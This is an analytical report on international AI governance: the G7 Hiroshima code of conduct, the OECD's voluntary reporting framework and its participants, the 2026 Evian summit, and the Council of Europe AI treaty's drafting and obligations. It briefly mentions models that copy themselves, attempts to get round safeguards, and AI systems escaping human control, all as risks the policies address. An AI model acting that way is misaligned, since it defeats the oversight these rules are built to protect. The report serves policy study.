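The G7's digital ministers did not mention a code of conduct when they met in April 2023. In their declaration (G7, 2023), they planned further talks on generative AI that could cover governance, copyright, transparency, disinformation and responsible use. They wanted the OECD to consider analysing the effect of policies and GPAI to run practical projects. Asia News Network (2023) reported that every minister talked about AI and that one participant called the discussions "very intense".

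The G7 leaders launched the Hiroshima AI Process in May, and over the summer the OECD compiled a report on G7 members' concerns, which included disinformation, copyright, privacy, fairness and safety. The ministers met again by video on 7 September for one hour, according to *Results of the G7 Digital and Tech Ministers' Meeting* (2023) from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. The meeting produced a full statement with ten possible principles for developers, so officials must have settled most of the wording beforehand. In the statement, the ministers called a code for these companies "one of the most urgent priorities for global society".

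In October the G7 consulted on a fuller text, the *International Draft Guiding Principles for Organizations Developing Advanced AI systems*, which had an eleventh principle on training data. On 30 October the leaders welcomed the final principles and the code. They also told their ministers to finish a wider policy framework by the end of the year, and the ministers endorsed it on 1 December.

| Date in 2023 | Text | Contents |
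|---|---|---|
| 7 September | Ministers' statement | Ten possible principles for developers, one line each |
| October | Draft guiding principles | Eleven principles with short explanations |
| 30 October | Guiding principles and code of conduct | Eleven points in each text, with more detail in the code |
| 1 December | Comprehensive Policy Framework | Both October texts, the OECD's report, joint projects and a twelfth principle |

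Later accounts often mix up the last two dates. *Hiroshima AI Process*, a timeline by the advocacy organisation Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), gives both, but one passage dates the leaders' agreement on the whole framework to 30 October.

The December framework added little for developers. Its twelfth principle applies to everyone who builds or uses advanced AI, and covers digital literacy, training and sharing information about new risks. The G7 ministers also wrote that people who use open-source advanced AI are not exempt from the applicable principles. For the following year, they planned a website listing the organisations that had committed to the code, and a proposal for monitoring those organisations.

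### How the principles and the code differ

The eleven headings in the G7's *Hiroshima Process International Guiding Principles for Organizations Developing Advanced AI System* are almost word for word the same as those in its *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*. The G7 wanted all AI actors to apply the principles where relevant, including organisations that only use advanced systems. The code is only for developers, which could be universities or public bodies as well as companies.

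The code is also longer and more practical than the principles. The principles, for example, cover testing in one paragraph about using a mixture of methods, while the code adds when and where to test and which risks to consider. Both texts call for a public report on every significant new release, but only the code lists what the report should contain.

The code is weaker than the principles on one point. Under the principles, organisations should not develop or deploy advanced systems in ways that "enable criminal misuse". The code uses "promote" instead of "enable", which makes it much easier to comply with, because almost any capable chatbot could enable some crime but very few companies would promote it.

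### The eleven actions

#### Testing

A company following the code would test a model at several points in its development, particularly before release, using its own staff and independent outsiders. The G7 named red-teaming as one method, in which people try to make a system do something harmful. The testers should work in a secure environment and consider a list of risks that includes help with biological weapons and models that copy themselves. The company should reduce the risks it finds, document the tests, and try to keep its data, processes and decisions traceable.

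The code does not specify how safe a system must be. The G7 wanted systems not to pose "unreasonable risks" but left companies to decide which risks were unreasonable. The introduction comes closest to a ban, stating that organisations should not develop or deploy systems that "pose substantial risks to safety, security and human rights", but the code does not define "substantial" either. If tests showed that a model could help a beginner carry out a cyber-attack, the company would have to decide for itself whether to add safeguards, delay the release or go ahead as planned.

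#### Monitoring after release

Once the model is available, the company should watch for weaknesses, incidents and misuse, and act on what it finds. The G7 encouraged developers to let outsiders report problems, for instance by paying a bounty to people who disclose flaws responsibly. The company should keep a record of reported incidents and work with others to fix the causes.

#### Public reporting

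Under the G7 code, developers should publish a transparency report with each significant new release. The report should detail the safety and human rights evaluations, the red-teaming results, the model's important limitations and its likely effects on matters such as privacy and discrimination. It should also be clear enough for users to interpret the model's output. The code does not define a "significant" release, so a developer could avoid a new report by presenting a more capable model as an update.

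#### Information sharing and internal rules

The G7 also asked developers to tell one another, governments and researchers about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get round safeguards. It suggested sharing evaluation reports and joining organisations that develop common safety practices. Sharing this information is riskier than publishing a report, because the companies compete and a description of a weakness can help an attacker. The code allows for these risks by protecting intellectual property and adding "as appropriate" to much of what developers should share. It sets no deadline for reporting an incident and names no authority to receive the report.

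The G7 asked companies to write and publish risk management policies, keep them up to date and train staff to follow them. It also asked companies to disclose, where appropriate, what they do with personal data, users' prompts and the system's output.

#### Security

The security action, one of the most specific, focuses on a model's weights, the numbers it learns during training. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's permission and can often remove its safeguards. The G7 asks developers to store the weights in a secure environment with limited access, assess their cyber-security regularly and run a programme to detect employees who might steal the weights. Developers should protect the weights as carefully as their most valuable trade secrets.

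This doesn't prevent a developer from publishing its model weights, as several companies do. The aim is to reduce theft and "unsanctioned release", which doesn't include releases the company chooses to make.

#### Labelling AI content

The G7 asked developers to mark images and text with a watermark or other data showing which service or model produced them. The data need not identify the user. Developers should also try to offer a tool for checking whether content came from their system, and the G7 encouraged labels or disclaimers that tell people when they are dealing with AI. All of this applies only where technically feasible.

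#### Research, standards and data

The G7 asked companies to give priority to research on safety, security, bias and disinformation, and to AI that helps with climate change, health and education. It did not specify an amount of money or share of staff time, so a firm with one grant programme and a medical project could reasonably say it had met both requests.

The G7 also asked developers to help international bodies write technical standards, including for watermarking, testing methods and cyber-security, and to use those standards where appropriate. In the last action, it encouraged companies to check the quality of training data, prevent systems from revealing confidential information, and put safeguards in place for privacy and copyright. It also restated their existing obligation to comply with applicable law.

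#### Was this specific enough?

On the day the texts came out, Sifted's *G7 countries agree voluntary AI code of conduct* (2023) presented the code as the first concrete guidance for AI companies in G7 countries. But in *Advancing the Hiroshima AI Process Code of Conduct* (2024), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, Gregory Allen and Georgia Adamson said that without further detail the eleven points were "too vague for AI developers to subscribe to or implement".

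Their criticism is fair for research and standards, where it is hard to imagine a large developer failing to comply. It is less fair for security and public reporting, because outsiders can see whether a company has published its red-teaming results.

### What did the members disagree about?

The main disagreement was over how far governments should regulate AI and whether they should do it the same way. When the code came out, the European Union was finishing a strict law, while Japan and the United States preferred a lighter approach, according to PYMNTS's *G7 adopts voluntary guidelines for AI industry*. Japan chaired the G7 that year. Its prime minister, Fumio Kishida, promised to support the use of AI in industry and the public sector while monitoring the risks, according to ThePrint.

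In their April declaration, the G7 ministers accepted that policies "may vary across G7 members". In September they specified that jurisdictions could use laws, voluntary commitments or a combination of the two.

This solved the political problem by leaving each government free to do what it already intended. It also made the code easy for American companies to accept. Inflection AI, a developer in California, supported the code on the day of its release and wrote in *We welcome the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct* that the code built on commitments companies had made at the White House in July.

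#### What changed between the draft and the final text

Comparing the October draft with the final principles shows where the governments, or the people they consulted, wanted gentler wording. The principle on training data changed most. Under the draft heading, "Implement appropriate data input controls and audits", developers were to commit to safeguards before and throughout training. The final heading replaces "controls and audits" with "measures and protections".

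The draft safeguards also covered data "which could result in harmful model capabilities". A developer might, for example, have removed detailed instructions for making a pathogen before training, so that the model never learned them. The final principles and the code do not mention such data. Dropping this provision was probably the change that mattered most for the safety of advanced systems, because removing knowledge from a model after training is harder than leaving it out.

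Other edits also softened the draft by calling for watermarking only "where technically feasible" and for managing risks throughout a system's life only "where feasible". The draft had told organisations not to build systems that "violate human rights", but the final text refers only to systems that pose substantial risks to human rights.

Other changes strengthened the text. The final version added evaluation reports to the information developers should share, and datasets to what they should secure. It also stated that public reporting should increase accountability.

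#### Did the code influence national laws?

Habuka and Socol de la Osa (2025) compared the code with AI regulation in the G7 countries and found them highly interoperable, meaning that a company could follow both without much conflict. This helps developers who operate in several countries. The finding is weaker evidence that the governments agree, because a code that leaves the strength of each measure open is compatible with both strict and light regulation.

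CSIS found signs of more direct influence. Members of the European Parliament told Allen and Adamson that the code had inspired some sections of the AI Act, and officials from the EU, Japan and the United States said the G7's work had helped them. But the interviewees are anonymous, and the Japanese government, which led the Hiroshima AI Process, paid for the study.

The parliamentarians also hoped to make the code more than voluntary in practice by having the EU presume that a company complying with it also met the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. CSIS thought this would work only if the G7 made its code much more detailed by February 2025, but the G7 concentrated on reporting in 2024. The leaders had promised to review and update the October texts as technology changed, but CAIDP's list of official documents up to December 2025 contains no new edition of either.

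### How does a company report to the OECD?

The code had no list of signatories and no means of checking them. The G7 only promised to develop monitoring tools with the OECD and others. In March 2024, G7 ministers met in Italy and agreed to find tools for monitoring organisations that committed to the code. A G7 working group then urged the OECD to design them, according to the OECD's *The G7 Hiroshima AI Process*.

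The OECD piloted a questionnaire with 20 organisations in 10 countries. The pilot ended on 6 September 2024, but its start date is uncertain. CAIDP's timeline gives 9 July, while the ministers who discussed the results in October wrote 19 July. The finished reporting framework opened on 7 February 2025, about fifteen months after the code.

A company first confirms that it is based in an eligible country. It then answers every question in the framework and declares that the answers are accurate to the best of its knowledge. The questions follow the code and cover how the company identifies and manages risks, what it publishes, how it governs itself, how it labels content, what safety research it does and what it does for wider global interests. The OECD publishes the submission in full, and the company must complete a new one at least every twelve months.

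Under the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OECD staff confirm that the organisation is eligible, has answered all the questions and has provided working links to supporting material. They do not assess whether the answers are true or whether the organisation's safety measures are any good. They may request further information that the public will not see.

The OECD's website lists the names and logos of companies that commit to the code and complete a report, under a "HAIP (Hiroshima AI Process) Brand". The OECD states that a listing is neither an endorsement nor a certificate of compliance. It can remove a company that stops reporting, provides inaccurate information or acts in a way that contradicts its submission.

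### Who reported, and who did not?

CAIDP names the seventeen organisations whose reports came out first, on 22 April 2025:

- **American technology companies:** Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Salesforce
- **Japanese companies:** Fujitsu, KDDI, NEC, NTT, Preferred Networks, Rakuten and SoftBank
- **Others:** AI21, Data Privacy and AI, Fayston Preparatory School, KYP.ai and TELUS.

The first group to report was a respectable start because it included four of the most important developers of advanced AI, but it was an odd mixture. It included a preparatory school, which used the same reporting form as OpenAI, and more Japanese companies than American ones, probably because Japan had launched the process and promoted it energetically. Meta, Elon Musk's xAI, Amazon and the French developer Mistral AI were missing.

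Later that year, the OECD published *How are AI developers managing risks?*, an analysis of 20 submissions from several industries and countries. It compares how the organisations identify and manage risks, inform the public, govern themselves, authenticate content and support safety research. The OECD describes the results as preliminary. They are best read as a survey of what companies were willing to write about their practices, since participation was voluntary and nobody had checked the answers. Developers with poor safety practices had good reason not to take part, so the sample probably makes the industry look more careful than it is.

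By 4 May 2026 the OECD had 25 reports, only eight more than on the first day of publication. At a G7 meeting in Montreal in December 2025, ministers had asked the OECD to make the reports easier to understand.

#### Version 2.0

The OECD launched a revised framework on 28 May 2026, after a pilot with organisations from seven countries. The new form is simpler, mainly to help small and medium-sized firms. It distinguishes between companies that develop models, build applications or only use AI systems, so that each can focus on the questions relevant to its role. It also covers AI agents and lets organisations refer to safety tools in an OECD catalogue instead of describing them.

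According to the OECD (2026), more than 50 organisations had pledged to report under the new version by its launch. If they all do, the number of reports will at least double. Amazon and Mistral AI joined the list, along with Cohere, Microsoft and OpenAI, which improves coverage of the leading developers.

Anthropic and Google were not on the list, even though both had reported in April 2025 and were due to report again within a year. The OECD accepts reports throughout the year, so their absence in May doesn't prove that they have withdrawn. Meta and xAI were not among the first reporters or the companies that made pledges. These gaps matter more than the total number of participants because the scheme is meant to cover "the most advanced AI systems".

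Many of the newcomers are also very different from the organisations the code was originally written for. They include RATP, which runs public transport in Paris, and Zalando, an online clothes shop. Their reports may well be useful for understanding how such organisations manage AI, but even a large number would reveal little about the risks of the most capable models.

### Are voluntary, unaudited reports worth having?

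In a statement before the 2025 G7 summit, CAIDP's president, Merve Hickok, and its founder, Marc Rotenberg, called the first reports a meaningful step towards public accountability. But they argued that "voluntary commitments will not provide the legal clarity needed to protect human rights", and urged the G7 to turn the Hiroshima principles into enforceable law. They also wanted governments to require the termination of any AI system that escapes human control. CAIDP made these criticisms as a member of a group of organisations that support the Hiroshima AI Process.

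The lack of an audit is a more basic weakness than the lack of a penalty. If a company reported that independent experts test all its models before release, when they test only some, the OECD could remove the company from the website for giving inaccurate information. But OECD staff do not look for such errors, so a journalist, an employee or a rival would have to find this one. A company that truthfully reported having no outside testing would break none of the listed rules and could keep its logo on the page.

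The OECD argues that the framework makes companies' measures public and comparable. Developers describe their safety work in different formats, and a single set of questions makes it easier to see what one company does that another doesn't. Smaller firms can copy good practices from larger ones. The OECD also argues that the common form fits with other voluntary commitments and risk management methods, which should save companies from describing the same work several times.

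Written answers also give critics specific statements to hold a company to. With yearly reports, anyone can compare a developer's answers with the previous year's and notice if it reports less outside testing, a change it could otherwise make quietly. This works only if companies keep reporting, and a developer with something to hide can let its listing lapse.

On balance, the reports are useful disclosures but weak evidence that companies follow the code. The OECD could not easily have done more on its own, because it has no power to enter a company's offices or examine a model. Proper audits would require governments to pass laws or companies to agree to inspections, and the G7 members had avoided agreeing on a common approach to regulation since April 2023.

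### What did the leaders decide at Evian in 2026?

The G7 leaders gave advanced AI little attention at their 2025 summit in Kananaskis, Canada, and instead launched a plan for AI adoption. Shamir and Khullar (2025) noted in *The G7 summit missed an opportunity for progress on global AI governance* that the discussions mostly left out the governance of leading models, and they connected this with a broader move away from AI safety.

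Two events put the subject back on the agenda before the summit in Evian, France, on 15–17 June 2026. Anthropic released its Mythos model, which exposed how vulnerable governments' and companies' computer systems were to attack. Then, a few days before the summit, the United States blocked foreign nationals from using the most advanced American models, so the other G7 members lost access to tools that could help them defend against the attacks they now feared.

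France invited twelve technology executives to a session with the leaders on the final day. Among them were Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Arthur Mensch of Mistral AI. *G7 Leaders–CEOs Cooperative AI Governance* (Kirton, 2026) notes that this was only the second formal summit session in the G7's history between leaders and business representatives.

Kirton, who studies the G7 at the University of Toronto, was optimistic the day before. He argued that the American government now needed its allies' help with cyber-security and competition with China, and that members had on average complied with 91% of the digital commitments they made at Kananaskis. That figure covers governments' own promises, many of which were easy to keep, and doesn't measure whether AI companies followed the Hiroshima code.

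In a joint statement, the G7 leaders promised to coordinate more closely on the risks and opportunities of advanced AI. They also said they would ask finance officials, regulators and cyber-security experts to assess how frontier models might affect financial stability, productivity and jobs, according to techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026). These assessments place no new duty on developers.

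#### Standards for frontier developers

Politico's *West plays nice on AI in bid to shut out China* (2026) reported that the main idea from the session was to define standards for companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Newsday (2026), President Emmanuel Macron urged the democracies to regulate advanced AI together, and Altman called for an "international forum" where countries could agree on safeguards. Altman added that technology companies should not be solely responsible for AI safety.

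The leaders were discussing this even though the G7 had published a code for the same companies less than three years earlier, perhaps because the code had never become precise enough to serve as a standard. The companies also had a reason to want common rules, because meeting one set is cheaper than meeting a different set in every country.

Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer but make it enforceable* welcomes the executives' proposal but considers it incomplete. Industry standards usually cover how a technology works and seldom address its effects on the people and businesses that depend on it. The article therefore recommends adding standards for the companies' behaviour, for example on giving other firms access to computing power, with audits to check compliance. It focuses more on competition than on dangerous capabilities, but standards for either would need a compliance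 check, which audits would provide. The leaders adopted no such standards at Evian.

#### Access to American models

Access was the more urgent question for most of the governments. Macron explored a scheme to let "trusted partners" use the most advanced American models and had discussed options with Amodei, according to Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026). The partners could be countries or companies. The National's *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs* (2026) reports that the stated purpose was to let G7 countries strengthen their defences against rivals such as China.

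The leaders discussed the scheme but did not finalize it, and they avoided the dispute that had made it necessary. Mensch told Politico that the suspension of Anthropic's models "wasn't addressed head-on" at the lunch, and that the conversation was about how much the countries' supply chains depended on one another.

Bitter (2026) calculated in *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* that digital matters made up a smaller share of the leaders' commitments than the 47% at Kananaskis. This was largely because the leaders made so many commitments on other subjects, so it is not good evidence that they had lost interest in technology.

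## What does the Council of Europe's AI treaty require?

The Framework Convention requires governments that join it to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must let people challenge decisions that violate their rights, manage the risks of AI systems and appoint independent bodies to oversee compliance. These duties are legally binding, unlike the OECD AI Principles and the Hiroshima code. But they apply to governments, not directly to AI companies, and each government can largely choose how to fulfil them. At the end of 2023 the negotiators still disagreed about how far the treaty should cover private companies, and three years later the treaty has not taken effect.

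### Who negotiated it?

In 2019 the Council of Europe set up a committee to study whether a treaty on AI was feasible. In 2022 a new Committee on Artificial Intelligence, chaired by the Swiss ambassador Thomas Schneider, took over and started to write one. The member governments had told it to draft a binding text of general principles that was also "conducive to innovation".

All 46 Council of Europe member states took part in negotiating the treaty, along with the European Union and eleven other states, according to its explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024). Seven of those other states were from the Americas (the United States, Canada, Mexico, Costa Rica, Peru, Argentina and Uruguay), and the other four were Japan, Australia, Israel and the Holy See. None of the eleven is a party to the European Convention on Human Rights, so the negotiators could not use it as a shared basis.

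Another 68 representatives of civil society and industry attended as observers. The explanatory report says they participated in the negotiations "together with States". However, *Council of Europe Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, by Statewatch, which monitors civil liberties in Europe, reported that the process excluded civil society groups at the request of the United States. Both accounts are probably right, but about different meetings. A smaller group drafted the text, and the full committee, which the observers attended, then discussed and approved it.

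### How did the draft change during 2023?

A framework convention sets out broad principles and leaves much of the detail to the countries that join. Cole (2024), in *AI Regulation and Governance on a Global Scale*, contrasts this approach, which leaves governments significant discretion, with a convention that lays down comprehensive rules. Later agreements can add detail on particular subjects.

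The committee worked on three drafts in 2023. Schneider and Council of Europe staff prepared the *Revised Zero Draft* (Council of Europe, 2023), dated 6 January, as a starting point. The *Consolidated Working Draft of the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (Council of Europe, 2023) followed on 7 July, after the committee's first reading. On 18 December the Council of Europe (2023) issued the results of a second reading, numbered CAI(2023)28.

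| | 6 January | 7 July | 18 December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private companies | In scope, along with public bodies | In scope, with no distinction from public bodies | Three options |
| National security | No exclusion, except for national defence | No exclusion from the scope, but exceptions to the principles where a country's law already allowed them | Four options, plus a proposed exclusion for defence |
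| Definition of AI | Statistical or mathematical methods that do work associated with human intelligence | A shorter definition along the same lines | The OECD's new definition |
| Human review | A right to have a person review decisions that affect human rights | "Effective procedural guarantees", with no right to human review | Similar guarantees, with a reference to the importance of human review or oversight |
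| Bans on certain uses | Governments must make them possible | Governments must create mechanisms for them | Same as July, but not yet agreed |
| Ratifications needed | Six, including four Council of Europe members | Five, including three members | Five, including three members |

The January text was only the chair's proposal, so the table does not show that governments agreed to a strong treaty and then backed out. In the July draft, an asterisk marked the provisions that the chair had written and the committee had not yet discussed, including the article on scope. The December draft is better evidence of what governments wanted because it set out their competing proposals in square brackets.

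Some provisions became weaker. The January and July drafts would have required governments to ensure "adequate" requirements for the safety and security of AI systems. The final text requires them only to promote reliability "as appropriate". The December draft also contained an article on protecting health, and possibly the environment, and another on protecting whistleblowers. The final text omits both articles, although its preamble mentions health and the environment.

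The January and July drafts listed arbitration and the International Court of Justice as options for settling disputes between governments, if the countries concerned agreed to use them. The December draft kept only negotiation and "other peaceful means".

### What was still in dispute in December 2023?

#### Private companies

The December draft offered three ways to deal with private companies:

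- The treaty would apply to any AI activity that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law, whoever carried it out.
- The treaty would apply to public authorities and anyone acting for them. For other private organisations, governments would promise only to take "appropriate steps".
- The treaty would apply to everyone, but governments would have a weaker duty for the private sector, where they would address risks "progressively".

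The draft did not name the supporters of each option, but Bertuzzi had reported in mid-2023 that the United States was pushing to exclude private companies. He thought this might severely limit the treaty's impact. The Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly (PACE), which consists of members of national parliaments, wrote in its opinion on the draft that it had always wanted the treaty to cover private actors.

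The European Data Protection Supervisor, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, also objected, even though his office was part of the EU's negotiating delegation. On the first day of the final meeting in March 2024, he warned that the draft could be a "missed opportunity" (EDPS, 2024). He argued that a treaty covering only public authorities would contradict the committee's instructions, which called for a "transversal" instrument, one that cuts across different areas.

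That word doesn't settle the question, because it could also describe a treaty that covers every area of government work, from policing to health. A stronger, practical argument is that companies build most AI systems, and that banks and employers use them to make decisions that matter a great deal to people. When the committee finished its text, Karine Caunes of CAIDP said she was disappointed that it did not fully cover the private sector, where AI systems have the greatest impact.

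#### National security

The four options on national security differed mainly in how much they left to a government's own judgement. The narrowest would have let a government restrict parts of the treaty only if its AI activities were "necessary to protect essential national security interests" and complied with international law. Two others would have exempted from the whole treaty any activities that protect essential security interests and comply with international law, and one of these also required respect for democratic institutions. Under the broadest, nothing in the treaty would have limited the measures that a government itself "determines are necessary" for its security, as long as it met its other international obligations.

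If a government had installed facial recognition in railway stations after a bomb threat, the narrowest option would have required it to show that the system was necessary before setting aside any of the treaty's rules. Under the broadest option, this treaty would have required only that the government itself considered the system necessary.

A separate proposal to exclude national defence was less significant than it looks, because the Council of Europe's founding Statute already places defence outside its remit.

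#### Would a narrower treaty gain more parties?

The main argument for weaker wording was that more countries would join. Bertuzzi had estimated that the treaty could bind more than 50 countries if all the negotiating parties signed. The United States mattered most because it was home to the leading AI companies. CAIDP's *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty* reports that even the Parliamentary Assembly, which wanted a stronger text, acknowledged that the drafters had to accommodate different legal and political traditions. According to Stoyanova's legal analysis of the final text, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, this negotiating context also helps to explain how the treaty deals with public and private users of AI.

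But wide membership is less useful if getting it means exempting the companies that make it valuable. An American signature, for example, would then do little for someone harmed by an American company's AI system.

The results so far give the argument limited support. Five of the eleven outside states have signed, including the United States, Canada and Japan, but none has ratified. No one can know how many would have signed a stricter text.

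### How did the negotiators settle the disputes?

The committee missed its target of finishing by the end of 2023, which GPD's *First thoughts on the revised zero draft* (2023) had called ambitious. It approved the text at its last negotiating session, on 11–14 March 2024. According to the Council of Europe's report on that meeting, *10th Plenary Meeting* (2024), the European network of national human rights institutions objected in a statement to the text's contents and to how the committee had examined them. CAIDP joined the statement and Equinet joined part of it. Equinet (2024), which represents 48 equality authorities in 38 European states, published its own critical observations and offered its members' help in implementing the treaty.

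The Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers adopted the treaty on 17 May 2024, and it opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September.

#### The compromise on companies

Article 3 of the final text (Council of Europe, 2024) treats the public and private sectors separately. Article 3(1)(a) requires each party, meaning a state or organisation that has consented to be bound, to apply the treaty to public authorities and to private actors working on their behalf. This covers a welfare office that uses software to check claims and a contractor that runs the software for it.

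Article 3(1)(b) covers all other private actors, such as a bank that uses AI to score its customers. A party must "address risks and impacts" from their activities. It can either apply the treaty's main obligations, in Chapters II to VI, to these actors or take "other appropriate measures". It must declare its choice when it signs or ratifies, and can change the declaration at any time.

This is close to the December option that separated public from private, but adds a stronger duty to act and a public declaration. The Council of Europe's explanatory report states that addressing a risk means more than acknowledging it. But it also accepts administrative and even voluntary measures, so a government could try to meet a binding obligation by encouraging companies to follow a voluntary code.

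Three signatories have made declarations, which appear in the Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, a page in the Dutch government's treaty register:

| Signatory | Date | Choice for private actors |
|---|---|---|
| Norway | September 2024, on signing | Will apply Chapters II to VI |
| Ukraine | May 2025, on signing | Will take "other appropriate measures" |
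| European Union | May 2026, on ratifying | Will apply Chapters II to VI through the AI Act |

Norway made the clearest commitment, in a single sentence with no conditions. The EU made the same choice but tied it to its existing AI Act. Its declaration covers companies that sell, supply or use AI systems in the EU, and adds that other EU laws may contribute. Those laws will probably be needed, because the AI Act keeps its strictest rules for uses that carry serious risk, while the treaty's principles are more general.

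Ukraine's declaration is much less informative. Article 3 requires a party to specify how it intends to deal with private actors, but Ukraine repeated the treaty's wording and named no measures. If other governments do the same, the declarations will do little to improve transparency.

The remaining 18 signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan, have not made declarations and need not do so until they ratify. The Parliamentary Assembly has urged Council of Europe members to recognise, when they ratify, that the treaty applies fully to private actors.

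#### The compromise on security

The final wording on national security resembles the December options that exempted national security activities from the whole treaty, but it is broader. Those options covered "essential" security interests and applied only "if" the activities complied with international law. The final text omits "essential" and exempts the activities "with the understanding that" they comply, which reads more like an expectation than a condition.

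The explanatory report narrows the national security exemption somewhat. According to the report, the treaty still covers ordinary police work unless national security is at stake, and if an agency uses a system for both security and another purpose, the treaty covers the other use. But the report is not an authoritative interpretation of the treaty, and the treaty does not specify who decides whether an activity concerns national security. In practice, the government involved will usually make that judgement first.

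### What must governments do under the final text?

The treaty covers AI systems from design to retirement. It exempts research on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. It has no separate rules for the most advanced models.

#### Principles

Under the general obligations in Articles 4 and 5, governments must keep AI activities consistent with their existing human rights obligations and try to prevent the use of AI to undermine elections, courts and other democratic institutions. They should also seek to protect fair access to public debate and people's ability to form opinions freely.

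Seven principles follow in Articles 7 to 13:

- human dignity and individual autonomy
- transparency and oversight, including ways to identify AI-generated content
- accountability for harm to human rights, democracy and the rule of law
- equality and non-discrimination
- privacy and the protection of personal data
- reliability
- safe innovation, for example by letting developers test systems under a regulator's supervision.

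For most of the treaty's requirements, a government must "adopt or maintain" measures. The word "maintain" lets a country rely on laws it already has. A state with good laws on discrimination and data protection could conclude that it needs no new ones on those subjects. The explanatory report confirms that the treaty is intended to make existing human rights effective when AI is involved, not to create new ones.

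The EDPS criticised the "very high level of generality" of the draft and its "largely declarative nature". He expected countries to apply such provisions differently, which would defeat the aim of giving AI developers and users a common set of rules. The explanatory report says the wording is deliberately general because the principles have to work in many rapidly changing situations.

Both points are reasonable. A detailed rule about chatbots written in 2023 might already be out of date. But technological change does not explain why the reliability principle applies only "as appropriate", or why governments are only "called upon" to set up supervised testing. Those phrases give governments more freedom without making the text more adaptable.

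#### Remedies

Articles 14 and 15 are more specific. For systems that could significantly affect human rights, governments must ensure that relevant information is documented and given to the authorities entitled to see it and, where appropriate, to the people affected. The information must be sufficient for those people to contest a decision that AI made or "substantially informed". They must also have an effective way to complain to a competent authority.

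If a welfare office refuses someone a benefit because of a computer-generated risk score, these rules are more useful to her than a general promise of fairness. They help her find out what role the score played and give her somewhere to complain.

The rules are limited because each government decides what counts as a significant effect on human rights and when AI has substantially informed a decision. The general duty to provide remedies also applies only to the extent that a country's other international obligations already require them.

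The treaty omits the right to human review that was in the January draft. Article 15 requires effective procedural safeguards for people when a system significantly affects their human rights, but it does not list those safeguards. The explanatory report gives human review before or after a decision as an example. A court might find that example helpful, but it is weaker than a right in the treaty itself.

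Governments must also "seek to ensure" that people know when they are dealing with AI rather than a human. According to the explanatory report, this would apply to chatbots on government websites, but not where the use of AI is obvious or where telling people would defeat the purpose of using it, as in some police operations.

#### Risk assessment and bans

Article 16 requires each party to have measures for identifying, assessing, preventing and reducing the risks of AI systems to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. These measures should reflect how severe and likely the harm is. They must continue throughout a system's life and include monitoring and written records. Where appropriate, they should also take account of the views of people whose rights are at stake and require developers to test a system before its first use and after significant changes.

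A government could sort AI systems into legal risk categories, as the EU has done, or require the organisations that build or use AI to carry out the assessments. The explanatory report suggests that testing may include giving independent auditors access to parts of a system. The treaty does not require such audits, but a government could use this article as the basis for a law that did.

The treaty does not ban any use of AI, but each government must "assess the need" for a ban, a moratorium or another measure when it considers a use incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. This duty is hard to breach because a government that never finds a use incompatible never has to make this assessment. The July and December drafts would have gone further by requiring governments to set up mechanisms for bans.

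Wiewiórowski was "deeply concerned" that the draft contained no red lines, meaning uses of AI that the treaty itself would prohibit from the outset. He pointed out that a protocol to an earlier Council of Europe treaty, on human rights and biomedicine, prohibits human cloning. The organisation's treaties can therefore contain clear bans, but human cloning is a much narrower subject than AI, and governments would have had to agree on which uses to prohibit.

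The Council of Europe's web page about the treaty uses the term "red lines", but only to mean that authorities can introduce bans or moratoriums, which governments could already do without a treaty.

### Who checks whether governments comply?

#### National oversight

Article 26 requires each party to set up or designate at least one body to oversee compliance. Each body must be independent and impartial, with enough powers, expertise and resources to do the job. A government could choose an existing body, such as its data protection authority or a human rights commission.

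The requirement to appoint and staff an oversight body is one of the treaty's firmest obligations. It isn't softened by phrases such as "as appropriate" or "seek to", and outsiders could see fairly easily if a government had failed to appoint a body or left it without staff. Organisations such as Equinet's members can also use the requirement as a good argument for more money.

#### The Conference of the Parties

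Internationally, a Conference of the Parties, made up of government representatives, will follow how the treaty works. It can discuss problems, recommend how to interpret the text, propose amendments, help settle disputes and hold public hearings. Its recommendations will not be binding, although the explanatory report says parties are expected to take them into account in good faith.

Each party must report to the conference within two years of joining, and periodically after that, on what it has done to apply the treaty in the public and private sectors. The conference will decide the format. The treaty sets no schedule for meetings. The Council of Europe's Secretary General will call one when necessary, or when most of the parties or the Committee of Ministers ask for one.

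According to the Council of Europe's web page, the conference will determine how far parties are implementing the treaty. The treaty's wording is more cautious and gives the conference the task of "facilitating" implementation. Much will depend on the rules of procedure, which the parties must adopt by consensus within a year of the treaty's entry into force. A demanding questionnaire could make the reports useful, but the consensus requirement would let a single government block it.

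The treaty does not create a court or let individuals complain to an international body. People in Council of Europe member states can still take violations of the European Convention on Human Rights to the court in Strasbourg, but people in Canada and the United States cannot.

#### Exceptions and withdrawal

Parties may make only one kind of reservation (a formal exception to their obligations). Federal countries can use it to reflect the division of power between their central government and their states or provinces. The central government must still apply the treaty, but where it cannot legislate for the states or provinces, it need only inform them of the provisions and encourage them to act. This could matter for the United States and Canada, which are both federal.

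EU countries will apply EU rules in their relations with one another, as long as doing so is consistent with the treaty's purpose. Any party can withdraw by giving notice, which takes effect a little over three months later.

### Has the treaty taken effect?

The treaty has not taken effect, because too few signatories have ratified it. Article 30 requires five ratifications, at least three of them by Council of Europe member states. Three months must pass after the fifth ratification, and the treaty then enters into force on the first day of the next month. A fifth ratification on 10 January, for example, would bring the treaty into force on 1 May.

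The treaty gained ten signatories on the first day in Vilnius, including the EU, the United Kingdom, the United States and Israel. Canada and Japan signed in February 2025. Albania became the 21st signatory on 15 June 2026, according to the Council of Europe (2026).

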